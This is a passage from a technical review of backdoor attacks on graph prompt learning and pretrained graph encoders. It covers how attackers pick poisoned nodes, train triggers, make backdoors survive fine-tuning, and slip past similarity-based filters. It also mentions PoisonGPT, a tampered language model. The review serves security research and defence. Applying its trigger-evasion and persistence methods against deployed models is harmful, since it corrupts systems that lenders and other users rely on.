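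BadSKP exploits this protection. The attacker calculates which node embeddings would steer the soft prompt towards a refusal or an irrelevant answer, then looks for fluent text that produces roughly those embeddings. In one version the attacker only edits the knowledge graph, while in the other the attacker also supplies the module that makes the soft prompts, much as the TGPA attacker supplies a prompt.

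### Who would install a malicious prompt?

Xue and colleagues say the dominant way to use these systems is to download a trusted model and then get a prompt from an open platform. They name Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, but give no example of a graph prompt on either. A graph prompt fits one encoder and one set of classes, so far fewer people could use it than a text prompt for a chatbot, which can suit thousands.

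Downloading a graph prompt saves little computation. Training one mainly requires labelled data, and a few examples per class are often enough. A user who has enough labels to check a downloaded prompt therefore probably has enough to train their own. A user without labels has more reason to download one but can't measure its accuracy.

The service provider in Lin and colleagues' scenario is more plausible. A customer paying for an adapted model would naturally hand over the graph, the labels and a description of the task, which is what the TGPA attacker needs to know. In the main tests, the attacker has 100 labelled nodes per class, or 700 of Cora's 2,708 papers. That is unusually many for prompt learning, and far more than the five per class that DTGBA uses.

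Without such a contract, assuming that the attacker has this knowledge is hard to justify. Lin, Gao and colleagues, from the same research group, assume the opposite in STAG, their later attack on graphs with text. They argue that users train the graph encoder privately and assign the labels themselves, so an attacker can realistically tamper only with public graphs and shared text encoders. Lyu, Han and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the system, but call this a worst-case analysis.

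Users can't read a learned prompt or an encoder's weights. The TGPA attacker might only need to open a few linked accounts to attach the trigger later. DTGBA also requires editing the target account's text, which is easy for a fraudster disguising their own account but not for someone trying to get a rival's account misclassified.

There seems to be no documented case of a backdoored graph prompt in real use. Lin and colleagues give none for TGPA. Xue and colleagues cite only one incident, which involved a language model called PoisonGPT. The company Mithril Security altered the model to give false answers about particular historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. The site hosted it for days without detecting the change. This shows that a tampered model can get past a public platform's checks, but the company altered the weights of a language model, not a graph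 prompt.

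## Prompts used as triggers

In TGPA and DTGBA, a malicious prompt applies to every input, and the attacker adds a separate trigger to the inputs they want the model to misclassify. In Krait, the attack by Song and colleagues, the trigger is itself a graph prompt, which the attacker trains with the same method the user relies on.

A subgraph prompt and a subgraph trigger are both small graphs that change the encoder's output without changing its weights. Training a prompt on systems papers with their true labels helps the model recognise them. If those papers are all labelled "security" instead, the same training produces a small graph that acts as a trigger, making the model classify systems papers as security papers.

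Sun and colleagues, who designed All-in-One, cite a proof that makes this plausible. For a frozen encoder $f$, a graph with edges $A$ and features $X$, and any change $g$ to the graph, there is a vector $p^*$ such that

$$f(A,\, X + p^*) = f(g(A, X)) + \text{error}$$

The change $g$ could be attaching a trigger, so a prompt can imitate a trigger to within the error. This doesn't guarantee a useful trigger, because the best vector may differ between graphs, while the attacker wants a single vector that works on nearly all of them.

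The form that prompts and triggers share may matter less than their shared training. Liu and Li trained subgraph triggers using several prompt methods, and attribute All-in-One's lead to the similarity between its prompts and the triggers. But on Cora, the ASR was 95.5% with All-in-One and 94.9% with GraphPrompt, whose prompt is a single vector. It was only 73.8% with GPF, which also uses a vector prompt, so the form of the prompt doesn't explain much of the variation.

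### Choosing which nodes to poison

In Krait, the attacker interferes with the user's prompt tuning by attaching the trigger to selected training nodes and changing their labels to the target class. Song and colleagues assume the attacker can also read embeddings and supply a custom loss function, as a malicious service provider could.

Nodes near a class boundary should be the easiest to move across it, but finding them normally takes a trained model. Krait instead uses the labels of each node's neighbours, in a score called label non-uniformity homophily (LNH):

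$$h_v = (1 - s_v) \sum_{y} \left| q_v(y) - \frac{1}{C} \right|$$

Here $s_v$ is the share of neighbours with the same label as node $v$, $q_v(y)$ is the share with label $y$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The first factor is large when few neighbours share the node's label. The sum is large when most neighbours belong to one class. For a systems paper with four neighbours and three possible classes, the scores are:

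| Neighbours | First factor | Sum | LNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 systems | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 systems, 2 security | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 security, 2 machine learning | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 security | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 machine learning | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The attacker ranks the nodes of the victim class by LNH, leaves out those with many neighbours, and poisons the highest-scoring ones. This takes less than a second on each dataset.

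However, the formula does not account for the target class. If the target is security, the last two papers in the table get the same score, although only the one with security papers as neighbours is near the boundary with that class. A paper with only one neighbour also gets the maximum score if that neighbour belongs to another class, but a single neighbour is weak evidence that the paper lies near any boundary.

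### Making the trigger

Song and colleagues describe three ways to generate a trigger:

- Invoke trains the trigger in advance, on samples that the attacker has relabelled. The attacker then attaches the finished trigger to the poisoned nodes, and ordinary prompt tuning begins.
- Interact trains the trigger and the ordinary prompt in one run. It attaches the trigger to the poisoned nodes first and adds the ordinary prompt afterwards.
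- Modify also uses one run, but adds the ordinary prompt first and the trigger afterwards.

The full attack also changes the loss. Song and colleagues measured how similar embeddings are to each class's centroid, the average embedding of that class. Prompt tuning usually made embeddings more similar to both the right centroid and the wrong one, and narrowed the gap between these similarities. This happened with and without a backdoor. An attacker wants a wide gap, so Krait adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

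$$\frac{\alpha}{|P|} \sum_{v \in P} \max\big(0,\; \beta - \mathrm{sim}(z_v, m_{\text{target}}) + \mathrm{sim}(z_v, m_{\text{victim}})\big)$$

$P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $z_v$ is the embedding of node $v$ with the trigger, and the two $m$ vectors are the centroids of the target and victim classes. The margin $\beta$ is 1 and the weight $\alpha$ is usually 10. If a systems paper with the trigger has a similarity of 0.6 to the security centroid and 0.5 to the systems centroid, its penalty before weighting is 0.9. Changing the similarities to 0.95 and 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.15.

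### Results for three kinds of attack

A one-to-one attack makes the model assign triggered nodes from one victim class to one target class. Song and colleagues use the smallest class as the victim and the largest as the target, because harmful content and loan defaults are usually rare. An all-to-one attack makes the model assign triggered nodes from every other class to the target. In an all-to-all attack, each class has a different target. Triggered nodes of class 1 should be classified as class 2, those of class 2 as class 3, and so on, with those of the last class classified as class 1.

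The tests use All-in-One with a graph transformer that GraphCL has pretrained. The four graphs are Cora, CiteSeer, Computers and Physics, a network of 34,493 authors who have written papers together. One test stays within a domain by pretraining on CiteSeer and tuning the prompt on Cora. The others pretrain on Physics and tune on CiteSeer or Computers. The attacker poisons 2% of the training nodes in each victim class, or 0.15% to 2% of all training nodes. The ASRs for the full attack are:

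| Transfer | Trigger | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer to Cora | Invoke | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| | Interact | 62.2% | 100% | 31.8% |
| | Modify | 59.6% | 100% | 31.9% |
| Physics to CiteSeer | Invoke | 100% | 100% | 8.8% |
| | Interact | 31.8% | 99.9% | 17.3% |
| | Modify | 43.3% | 100% | 16.1% |
| Physics to Computers | Invoke | 99.5% | 100% | 25.3% |
| | Interact | 31.1% | 99.8% | 18.4% |
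| | Modify | 38.1% | 99.6% | 17.8% |

In the two Physics tests, clean accuracy stayed within about two points of that of an ordinary prompt. A single-node trigger could still reach 100% success in one-to-one and all-to-one attacks.

On Cora, Invoke reached a 100% ASR with two poisoned nodes in the one-to-one attack and 22 in the all-to-one attack. The two nodes don't include the samples the attacker relabelled to train the trigger in advance. Interact and Modify, which must learn the trigger during the user's tuning, did much worse with so few nodes. But Song and colleagues report that every method reached 100% in one-to-one attacks once they poisoned 5% of the victim class. That is four or five nodes on Cora, so training the trigger in advance saves only a few poisoned nodes.

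Invoke may not need any poisoned nodes. It had an ASR of 94.2% on Cora with two randomly chosen nodes and no centroid penalty. GCBA's natural backdoor works on a clean encoder, and an Invoke trigger might too, but Song and colleagues don't report a test without poisoning.

The low poisoning rates also depend on having many labels. Judging by the node counts, about half of Cora's papers served as labelled training data, whereas prompt learning is most useful when labels are scarce. With five labelled papers per class, changing one label would poison 20% of that class's labels.

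The one-to-one results on Computers need a baseline, but Song and colleagues don't report a flipping rate. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy on this dataset was 61.9% but the F1 score was only 28.3%, which suggests that the model rarely recognises the smaller classes. It may therefore put many nodes of the smallest class into the largest one without any trigger, and the ASR would count these as successes.

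### Which parts of Krait help

Song and colleagues compared the full attack with two simpler versions that lack the centroid penalty, one that selects nodes at random and one that uses LNH. For Invoke in the one-to-one attack on Computers, the ASR was 53.5% with random selection, 43.2% with LNH, and 99.5% with the full attack.

LNH beat random selection in only 10 of the 27 combinations of transfer, trigger method and attack type, while adding the centroid penalty raised the ASR in 25. Krait might work just as well without LNH, but no version combines random selection with the penalty to test this.

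### All-to-all and black-box failures

In the all-to-all attack on Cora, Invoke scored 6.7%, below the 14.3% expected from random guessing. With Interact, the full attack scored 31.8%, worse than the 42.4% with random selection. Song and colleagues blame both the short tuning, which leaves little time to learn several targets, and LNH, which may pick nodes near the wrong class.

A more basic obstacle to an all-to-all attack is that Krait uses the same trigger for every class. A trigger that maps all nodes to one target embedding can't produce seven different labels. The triggered embedding must still depend on the node's original class, which is almost the opposite of what an all-to-one attack needs.

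In the black-box version, the attacker no longer has access to embeddings or to the user's loss function. The attacker makes a trigger with a public copy of All-in-One and a different encoder, then attaches it to relabelled nodes in the user's training data. In the Cora test, the attacker poisoned 10% of each victim class, or nine nodes in the one-to-one attack and 96 in the all-to-one attack.

| Encoder used to make the trigger | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all |
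|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer, as in the user's system | 100% | 100% | 8.8% |
| Graph convolutional network | 41.3% | 98.4% | 30.3% |
| Graph attention network | 26.7% | 71.5% | 6.2% |

The one-to-one attack therefore works well only if the attacker correctly guesses the user's architecture. Calling it "black-box" also understates the attacker's access, since the attacker still changes training labels and knows how large a neighbourhood the user extracts around each node.

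### Can homophily reveal the trigger?

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other. Song and colleagues measured it in two ways. For local-subgraph homophily, they compared the features of each node in the target's neighbourhood with the combined features of that node's own neighbours, then averaged the results. For global-view homophily, they compared the embedding of the target's whole neighbourhood with the embeddings of adjacent nodes' neighbourhoods.

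Song and colleagues tested eight combinations of pretraining graph and target graph. In seven, ordinary prompt tuning generally lowered local homophily and raised global homophily, and tuning with a backdoor did the same. The exception was the transfer from Computers to Cora, where an ordinary prompt reached only 30% accuracy. They conclude that the backdoor would be hard to find with detectors based on homophily.

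Benign prompts and triggers may both reduce homophily, but this is weak support for that conclusion because the reductions can differ in size. Suppose a paper node with features (1, 0) has one neighbour with the same features. The cosine similarity between the paper's features and the sum of its neighbours' features is 1. Attaching a benign prompt node with features (0.5, 0.5) lowers the similarity to 0.95, and attaching a trigger node with features (0, 1) as well lowers it to 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the trigger without flagging the benign prompt.

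The measurements also come from a different attack. To raise the ASR to nearly 100%, Song and colleagues poisoned half of the victim class, which made up 10.5% to 25.3% of all training nodes, and used the smallest class as the target instead of the largest. They did not run a homophily detector on the resulting graphs.

For the main attack, the paper reports only the average difference in local homophily between clean and triggered samples. In the one-to-one attack with Invoke, this difference was 3.0 percentage points on Cora and 11.0 on CiteSeer. The CiteSeer difference may come mostly from the victim class, since it was 9.6 points even with random selection and fell to 4.0 in the all-to-one attack, which uses several victim classes. On Computers, the difference was −5.3 points with LNH alone and 4.7 with the full attack. Although each difference looks small, the penalty evidently changed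 the triggered samples' average local homophily by about ten points.

Other backdoors do leave a gap in similarity between clean and poisoned nodes. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each node's features with those of its neighbours under four attacks on supervised GNNs. On Cora, the average similarity was 0.18 for clean nodes and 0.12 to 0.14 for poisoned ones. On a large citation network, an attack that alters only node features lowered it from 0.81 to 0.09. UGBA's trigger nodes were much harder to distinguish, at 0.16 on Cora, because UGBA makes them resemble their victim nodes.

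Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that poisoned nodes have lower average similarity under any effective attack. This seems too general, because an attacker could choose systems papers surrounded by security papers and add security words to them, making them more similar to their neighbours. LNH favours this kind of victim. Krait was not one of the four attacks they measured, so it is unclear whether homophily would reveal it.

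### Does Krait need subgraph prompts?

Lin and colleagues, who designed TGPA, object that Krait mainly targets All-in-One and doesn't work with vector prompts. The disguise does require a subgraph prompt. GraphPrompt multiplies embeddings by a vector inside the user's system, and an attacker outside that system can't attach such a vector to a paper or an account.

The other parts of the method (LNH, the changed labels and the centroid penalty) don't require a particular kind of prompt, and an attacker could make a trigger with All-in-One and use it against someone who uses GraphPrompt. This might work, since Liu and Li's triggers work across several learning methods. But Song and colleagues tested only All-in-One, and Lin and colleagues didn't test Krait.

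Lin and colleagues also object that Krait doesn't address users who later fine-tune the prompt or the task header, and Song and colleagues report no such test. The omission matters less if the attacker has corrupted the user's only tuning run, because the user has no obvious reason to tune again. But if a provider delivers the finished prompt and the user retrains it on clean labels, the new training data would contain no poisoned nodes. The attack would then depend on whatever remains of the old prompt and on how the frozen encoder responds to the trigger.

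## What survives linear probing, fine-tuning and retrained prompts

Users of a pretrained encoder nearly always train something on their own clean data. Whether this removes a backdoor depends first on where the attacker put it. For example, a new classifier replaces a backdoored header but doesn't change a backdoored encoder.

The table orders the main tests by what the user trains. A range covers all datasets and models in a test. A dash means there is no "before" figure, because the system can't classify anything until the user trains a classifier.

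| Attack | What the user trains | Tested on | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBA poisoning | New classifier | Five datasets | – | 73.3–100% |
| GCBA crafting | New classifier | Five datasets | – | 81.8–100% |
| GCBA natural backdoor | New classifier | Five datasets | – | 64.5–100% |
| CrossBA | New prompt and header | Five kinds of mismatch | – | 87–100% |
| TGPA | Supplied header | Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed | 88.3–94.2% | 74.6–78.1% |
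| TGPA | Own header in place of the supplied one | Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed | 88.3–94.2% | 81.0–87.5% |
| TGPA | Supplied prompt | Cora | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| TGPA | Supplied prompt and header | Cora | 91.3% | 80.1% |
| DTGBA | Supplied prompt | Cora, CiteSeer | 92.9%, 95.3% | 55.7%, 49.9% |
| DTGBA++, most noise | Supplied prompt | Cora, CiteSeer | 98.6%, 99.7% | 72.8%, 89.5% |
| CrossBA | Encoder | Two foundation models | 82.0–96.8% | 78.0–93.8% |
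| GFM-BA | Encoder | Two foundation models | 98.4–100% | 96.0–99.3% |

The tests use different models and amounts of training, so a higher number in the last column doesn't always mean a more durable attack.

### A new classifier on a frozen encoder

Linear probing doesn't change the encoder, so a classifier should inherit the backdoor if the triggered embeddings lie near the target class. The GCBA results confirm this. Zhang and colleagues call linear probing "fine-tuning a downstream classifier", which is easy to confuse with fine-tuning the encoder.

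Collecting more labels wouldn't help the user much. If a triggered systems paper and a genuine security paper have the same embedding, any classifier that sees only embeddings must give them the same label, no matter how large it is or how many labelled papers it was trained on. In practice the two embeddings are close but not identical, so a flexible classifier could separate them if it were trained on triggered papers with correct labels, but the user has none.

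A new classifier may give CrossBA's target embedding a different label. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the user also trains a new prompt, which could move triggered graphs away from that embedding. Any such effect would be accidental, because the user trains the prompt only on clean graphs.

### Worst-case training for a backdoored prompt

The TGPA attacker supplies the prompt and header, both of which the user may retrain. Lin and colleagues prepare for this by treating fine-tuning as an unknown change $\delta$ to the prompt $p$. The attacker trains the prompt and the header $q$ to minimise

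$$L_{\text{clean}}(p, q) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\text{bkd}}(p + \delta,\, q)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean nodes. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the backdoor loss after the most damaging change of length at most $\epsilon$. If the backdoor works after that change, it also works after every other change within the limit.

Consider again the prompt vector (1, 1, 5), which made the model classify a triggered systems paper as security. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the third number. The table shows how similar the triggered paper is to each class average:

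| Third number of the prompt | Similarity to security | Similarity to systems | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Systems |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Security |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Security |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.16 | Security |

The backdoor works as long as this number stays above about 3.2. If the attacker expects it to change by up to 2, a value of 5 is too low, because it could fall to 3. Training therefore raises the value, perhaps to 6, so that a drop of 2 would still leave it at 4, above the threshold.

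In practice, the attacker uses several steps of gradient ascent to approximate the worst change to the prompt, then holds that change fixed while updating the prompt and header. The attacker trains the trigger generator against the altered prompt as well.

The best balance on Cora came with $\lambda$ = 50 and $\epsilon$ = 5, a ball that leaves room for sizeable changes to the prompt. If all 128 numbers in the prompt were close to 1, its length would be about 11.3, and fine-tuning could change it by 44% of that length without leaving the ball. Larger values of $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ raised the ASR after retraining but at first lowered clean accuracy.

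### Updating or replacing the header

Lin and colleagues tested retrained headers with GraphPrompt, whose header is the average embedding of each class. Fine-tuning this header means including the embeddings of new clean nodes in the averages. In a separate test, the user ignores the supplied header and makes one from clean data, but keeps the attacker's prompt.

| Dataset | ASR, nothing retrained | ASR, header updated | ASR, header updated, no worst-case loss | ASR, user's own header |
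|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3% | 76.3% | 41.0% | 81.0% |
| CiteSeer | 94.2% | 78.1% | 45.2% | 87.5% |
| PubMed | 88.3% | 74.6% | 37.6% | 81.0% |

In Lin and colleagues' results, updating the header lowers the ASR by 15.0, 16.1 and 13.7 percentage points, or 16.4%, 17.1% and 15.5% of the original ASR. Their claim that the ASR drops by less than 5% is wrong by either measure.

The worst-case loss still makes a large difference. Without it, the ASR on PubMed falls almost to the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. On Cora and CiteSeer, the ASR stays well above chance but below 50%.

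A user may have little reason to keep the updated header. On Cora, updating the header lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 67.6% with a clean prompt and from 73.2% to 67.5% with TGPA's prompt. Accuracy also fell on PubMed, while on CiteSeer it fell slightly with the clean prompt and rose slightly with TGPA's. A user who checked these results on Cora would probably go back to the old header, and the backdoor would then work as well as before.

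The attack also does better against a completely new header than against an updated one, which is strange because an update only dilutes what the attacker put into the class averages, while a new header removes it entirely. For example, if an average contains 100 clean and 20 triggered papers, adding another 100 clean papers reduces the triggered share from 17% to 9%.

The comparison may not be reliable. On Cora, the four weaker attacks have exactly the same success rates in both tests, ranging from 3.4% to 16.4%, even though the clean models differ in accuracy by five points. Someone may have copied these figures from one test to the other.

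The test with the user's own header shows that TGPA doesn't depend on the supplied header, but it doesn't show how much the malicious prompt contributes to the attack.

### Retraining the prompt

On Cora, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the prompt, first alone and then together with the header. The table combines these results with those for the header alone.

| Part fine-tuned | ASR with the worst-case loss | ASR without it |
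|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.6% |
| Prompt | 89.7% | 85.4% |
| Header | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| Prompt and header | 80.1% | 39.1% |

The loss simulates changes to the prompt, but it makes little difference when the user fine-tunes only the prompt. The ASR then drops by just 3.2 points even without the loss. The loss helps mainly when the header changes, although it doesn't simulate header changes.

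A wider margin could explain this. In the example, raising the third number from 5 to 6 increases the gap between the two similarities from 0.24 to 0.35, so the class averages can move further before the prediction changes. An attacker who prepares for one kind of retraining therefore also gets some protection against the other.

Fine-tuning on clean data may have changed TGPA's prompt very little. The prompt makes hardly more mistakes on clean data than a clean prompt does, so the clean loss is already low when fine-tuning starts, and nothing in the data penalises the backdoor.

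DTGBA, the attack on graphs with text, was much less durable. Xue and colleagues trained the malicious prompt with five labelled nodes per class, then fine-tuned it on ten new clean nodes per class. GraphCLIP, the model they attacked, has no header, so the attacker had trained only the prompt. On Cora, fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 92.9% to 55.7%. It also raised clean accuracy from 68.0% to 73.7%, so the user has a good reason to do it.

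The three older trigger generators that Xue and colleagues adapted did much worse. After fine-tuning, their success rates were 16% to 17% on Cora and about 5% on CiteSeer.

DTGBA++, a variant meant to resist fine-tuning, adds random noise of size at most $\epsilon$ to the prompt when computing both the clean loss and the backdoor loss during training. The attacker also trains on extra copies of the graphs with some nodes and edges removed.

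| Dataset and attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, DTGBA | 92.9% | 55.7% |
| Cora, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 93.9% | 61.7% |
| Cora, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 1 | 97.0% | 67.2% |
| Cora, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 2 | 98.6% | 72.8% |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA | 95.3% | 49.9% |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 0.5 | 95.0% | 50.2% |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 3 | 99.2% | 76.8% |
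| CiteSeer, DTGBA++, $\epsilon$ = 5 | 99.7% | 89.5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the noise. With little noise, DTGBA++ does no better than DTGBA on CiteSeer, even though it still trains on the altered graphs. On Cora, the altered graphs may account for a few points of the improvement.

Random noise prepares a backdoor less well than TGPA's worst-case change of the same length. In 128 dimensions, a random step of length 5 typically moves the prompt only about 0.44 in any particular direction, while a worst-case step can move it the full 5 in the direction that most harms the backdoor. This may be why DTGBA++ needs so much noise, though the two attacks use different models and their values of $\epsilon$ aren't directly comparable.

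DTGBA also rewrites the victim's text, so some of the 55.7% success remaining on Cora could come from this false evidence rather than the malicious prompt. On CiteSeer, the rewritten text alone rarely fooled a classifier, so most of the remaining 49.9% must come from the trigger nodes or the old prompt.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Fine-tuning the encoder changes the weights that turn a trigger into the target embedding, but clean data may leave some of them unchanged. In the first layer of a typical GNN, each word has its own weights, which get no gradient if the word never appears in the fine-tuning data. If a trigger uses only such words, fine-tuning barely changes the first layer's response to it, although later layers may change.

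Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer GNN on Cora and found that most weights changed only slightly, while a few changed a lot. An attacker would want triggers that depend on the weights that change little. Attackers of language models already use rare words as triggers for this reason, and Luo and colleagues cite this as the inspiration for GFM-BA's method.

GFM-BA doesn't change any weights, so "anchoring" the backdoor means choosing suitable triggers:

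1. The attacker blends pairs of pretraining graphs into artificial graphs, which stand in for the unknown data of future users.
2. The attacker scores each weight by its importance for the pretraining loss on these graphs.
3. The attacker makes five copies of the encoder and adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights in each.
4. The trigger generator learns to produce triggers that reach the target embedding in all five copies.

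The score for weight $\theta_k$ comes from research on pruning, which removes unimportant weights from a network:

$$I(\theta_k) = \left(g_k\theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_k H_k \Theta\right)^2$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss for this weight, $\Theta$ is the vector of all weights, and $H_k$ is one row of the matrix of second derivatives. The score estimates how much the loss would change without the weight. The noise has a standard deviation equal to 10% of the weight's size.

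The generator's extra loss is the average of its five losses plus their variance. A trigger that relies on the noisy weights reaches the target in some copies but not others, so it has a higher loss than one that relies on stable weights.

A weight's importance score may not predict how far fine-tuning will move it. Suppose one weight has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, and another has a value of 0.01 and a gradient of 5. If we ignore the second derivatives, their scores are 1 and 0.0025. The method treats the second weight as stable, but plain gradient descent would move it ten times as far as the first. Luo and colleagues measured how far weights moved during fine-tuning, but didn't compare those distances with the importance scores.

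They also offer a proposition that a GNN's output can be insensitive to some changes in its weights. This is true almost by definition, because they consider only weight changes that leave the output for some input unchanged to a first approximation. The proposition doesn't establish that fine-tuning changes the weights in this way, or that the input contains a useful trigger.

In the durability test, the encoders of SAMGPT and MDGPT were fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001 and five labelled nodes per class. The rest of the adaptation was the same as in the main tests.

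| Model and dataset | CrossBA: ASR before and after | GFM-BA: ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 95.2% → 90.5% | 100% → 98.7% |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 96.8% → 87.4% | 100% → 96.0% |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 92.0% → 91.4% | 100% → 98.6% |
| MDGPT, Cora | 95.1% → 93.8% | 100% → 99.3% |
| MDGPT, Photo | 82.6% → 78.0% | 98.4% → 97.8% |
| MDGPT, Computers | 82.0% → 79.6% | 99.2% → 98.4% |

GFM-BA loses 0.6 to 4.0 points and CrossBA loses 0.6 to 9.4. GFM-BA has the smaller drop in five of the six tests. The exception is Computers with SAMGPT, where GFM-BA loses 1.4 points and CrossBA loses 0.6. That test set has only 100 nodes, so the difference amounts to four predictions over five runs.

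CrossBA's results also vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 17 points after fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence that anchoring makes the backdoor more durable. Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an ablation on Photo and Computers, where the attack survived fine-tuning less well without the extra loss.

CrossBA has no anchoring step, so its survival suggests that the fine-tuning was gentle. Luo and colleagues report the attack success rate after fine-tuning but not the clean accuracy, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning helped the user.

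The adapted GCBA attacks, which aim at cluster centres, lost 6.9 to 13.2 points on Cora and Photo with SAMGPT. The figures for Computers contain an error, because the reported drops of 6.6 and 5.6 points match a calculation from the starting values of a different model, GCOPE. From SAMGPT's starting values, the drops would be 37.8 and 27.4 points. Either the final figures also belong to GCOPE, or fine-tuning weakened these attacks far more than reported.

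In all these encoder tests, an attack succeeds if the trigger produces any fixed class, so the tests wouldn't reveal a trigger whose label had changed from "security" to "systems" during fine-tuning. GFM-BA's attacker could send new trial queries and choose another target embedding, but Luo and colleagues didn't test the chosen-label attack on a fine-tuned encoder.

### Longer training and fresh starts

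With five labels per class, Cora has 35 labelled papers. A company with thousands of labelled accounts could fine-tune every layer for much longer, or at a higher learning rate, without overfitting so quickly. None of these experiments tests that case. Long training could move the triggered embeddings well away from the target class, and we can't reliably predict how far from a drop of a few points after gentle fine-tuning.

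There is also little evidence on attacks that aim at a known class. GCBA's original crafting attack uses real examples of the target class, whereas the versions in the fine-tuning test use cluster centres and start with a much lower ASR. The original might last longer, because fine-tuning for a task that includes the target class should keep members of that class together, but the attack would last only if the triggered nodes moved with them.

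The retraining results for prompts come from GraphPrompt, whose header has no weights, and GraphCLIP, which has no header. They therefore don't show what happens when a user retrains either GPPT's task tokens or the classifier that usually comes with All-in-One. GPPT would be particularly interesting to test because replacing its task tokens would remove everything the attacker supplied except the trigger.

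With GraphPrompt, a user can do the same by discarding both the prompt and the header. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both, but started from the attacker's prompt. Because the encoder is clean, starting from random values would leave the attacker with only a trigger made for the discarded prompt. A user who already has enough labels to fine-tune the prompt should need little more to train a new one.

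## Detecting and removing these backdoors

Training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, so a cautious user needs a defence that targets it directly. Someone who downloads an encoder has its weights and some clean data for their own task, but usually not the graph used for pretraining. Sui and colleagues assume these conditions in GDetox, a method for cleaning backdoored encoders. Their defender has 5% of the task's data (a little over 100 papers on Cora) and doesn't know the trigger.

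An honest developer has more options, such as inspecting the pretraining graph or training on random subsamples of it.

### Why label checks find little

Many GNN defences were designed for supervised training, where a poisoned node typically has the content of one class and the label of another. A defender can search the training data for this mismatch. GCBA poisoning creates no mismatch, because the attacker attaches triggers to genuine security papers and pretraining uses no labels. The user's own labels are also correct. TGPA changes labels, but only in the attacker's private training data.

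Krait is an exception, since it changes labels in the user's training graph, but the change may be hard to notice. Krait favours nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to another class. For example, if a systems paper has four security papers as neighbours, relabelling it "security" makes it look more normal.

Supervised defences can still have some effect. DShield, which looks for discrepancies between nodes' features and labels, reduced GCBA's attack success rate on Cora from 88.2% to 7.1% when Sui and colleagues adapted it to work without labels. They attribute DShield's weakness to the absence of changed labels, but this result is better than that explanation would suggest.

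### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

A user can also filter the encoder's inputs without changing the encoder. Connected nodes tend to be similar (homophily), so an edge between two very different nodes is suspicious. In a citation graph, the simplest filter calculates the Jaccard similarity of two linked papers, which is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either, and deletes the edge if the result is zero.

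Zhang and colleagues applied this filter to the crafting and natural versions of GCBA, using GRACE on Cora. It gave some protection against small triggers but failed against large ones. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the victim has 18 words, an average number for Cora, and words occur independently and equally often:

| Trigger | Words in the trigger | Chance that it shares no word with the victim |
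|---|---|---|
| Crafting, default budget | 32 | 67% |
| Natural backdoor, default budget | 233 | 4% |

The larger trigger passes because it contains so many words that some overlap is almost certain. A stricter threshold of 0.08 would catch it, since the Jaccard similarity would be only 18/233, or about 0.077, even if the trigger contained all 18 of the victim's words. But that threshold would also delete a genuine link between two 18-word papers that share only two words.

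GNNGuard is a GNN architecture that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes and removes the weakest ones. It uses cosine similarity by default. Zhang and colleagues adapted GCBA to it by starting the trigger from the victim's own features instead of those of a random node. The ASRs remained high:

| Pretraining | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
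| GRACE | 68.0% | 57.5% | 95.9% | 88.4% | 54.8% |
| GCA | 52.8% | 57.9% | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| CCA-SSG | 78.8% | 58.8% | 98.2% | 87.1% | 100% |

The paper doesn't specify which of GCBA's three attacks was tested against GNNGuard. The loss of 5.6 to 8.6 points of clean accuracy on Cora looks most like that of the crafting attack, which had an attack success rate of 92.5% to 96.3% there without GNNGuard. If so, GNNGuard helped noticeably on Cora, but not enough for a lender to rely on.

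An attacker can evade the filter simply by copying the victim's features. If a trigger starts with the victim's 18 words and adds 14 others, the cosine similarity is 0.75. With 215 added words, it is still 0.28. Pan, Chen and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.18 between clean Cora nodes and their neighbours, so both triggers would be more similar to the victim than a typical genuine neighbour is.

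### Triggers trained to pass the filter

Lyu and colleagues tested CrossBA against a filter that removes edges between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold, then discards the smaller of the two resulting pieces. CrossBA's loss includes a term for making triggers resemble their anchor nodes, and its attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 70% in all five kinds of mismatch and above 90% in the cross-domain tests. The adapted GCBA attacks, which lack this term, stayed below 50% in the cross-domain tests, though some of them had already failed without the filter.

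On CiteSeer, the similarities of CrossBA's trigger edges had nearly the same distribution as those of clean edges, even though CrossBA uses the same trigger for every victim. For example, if two victims have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a trigger with features (1, 1) can't match either exactly, but it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both. The trigger doesn't need an exact match to get past the filter, which only removes edges that are less similar than most genuine ones.

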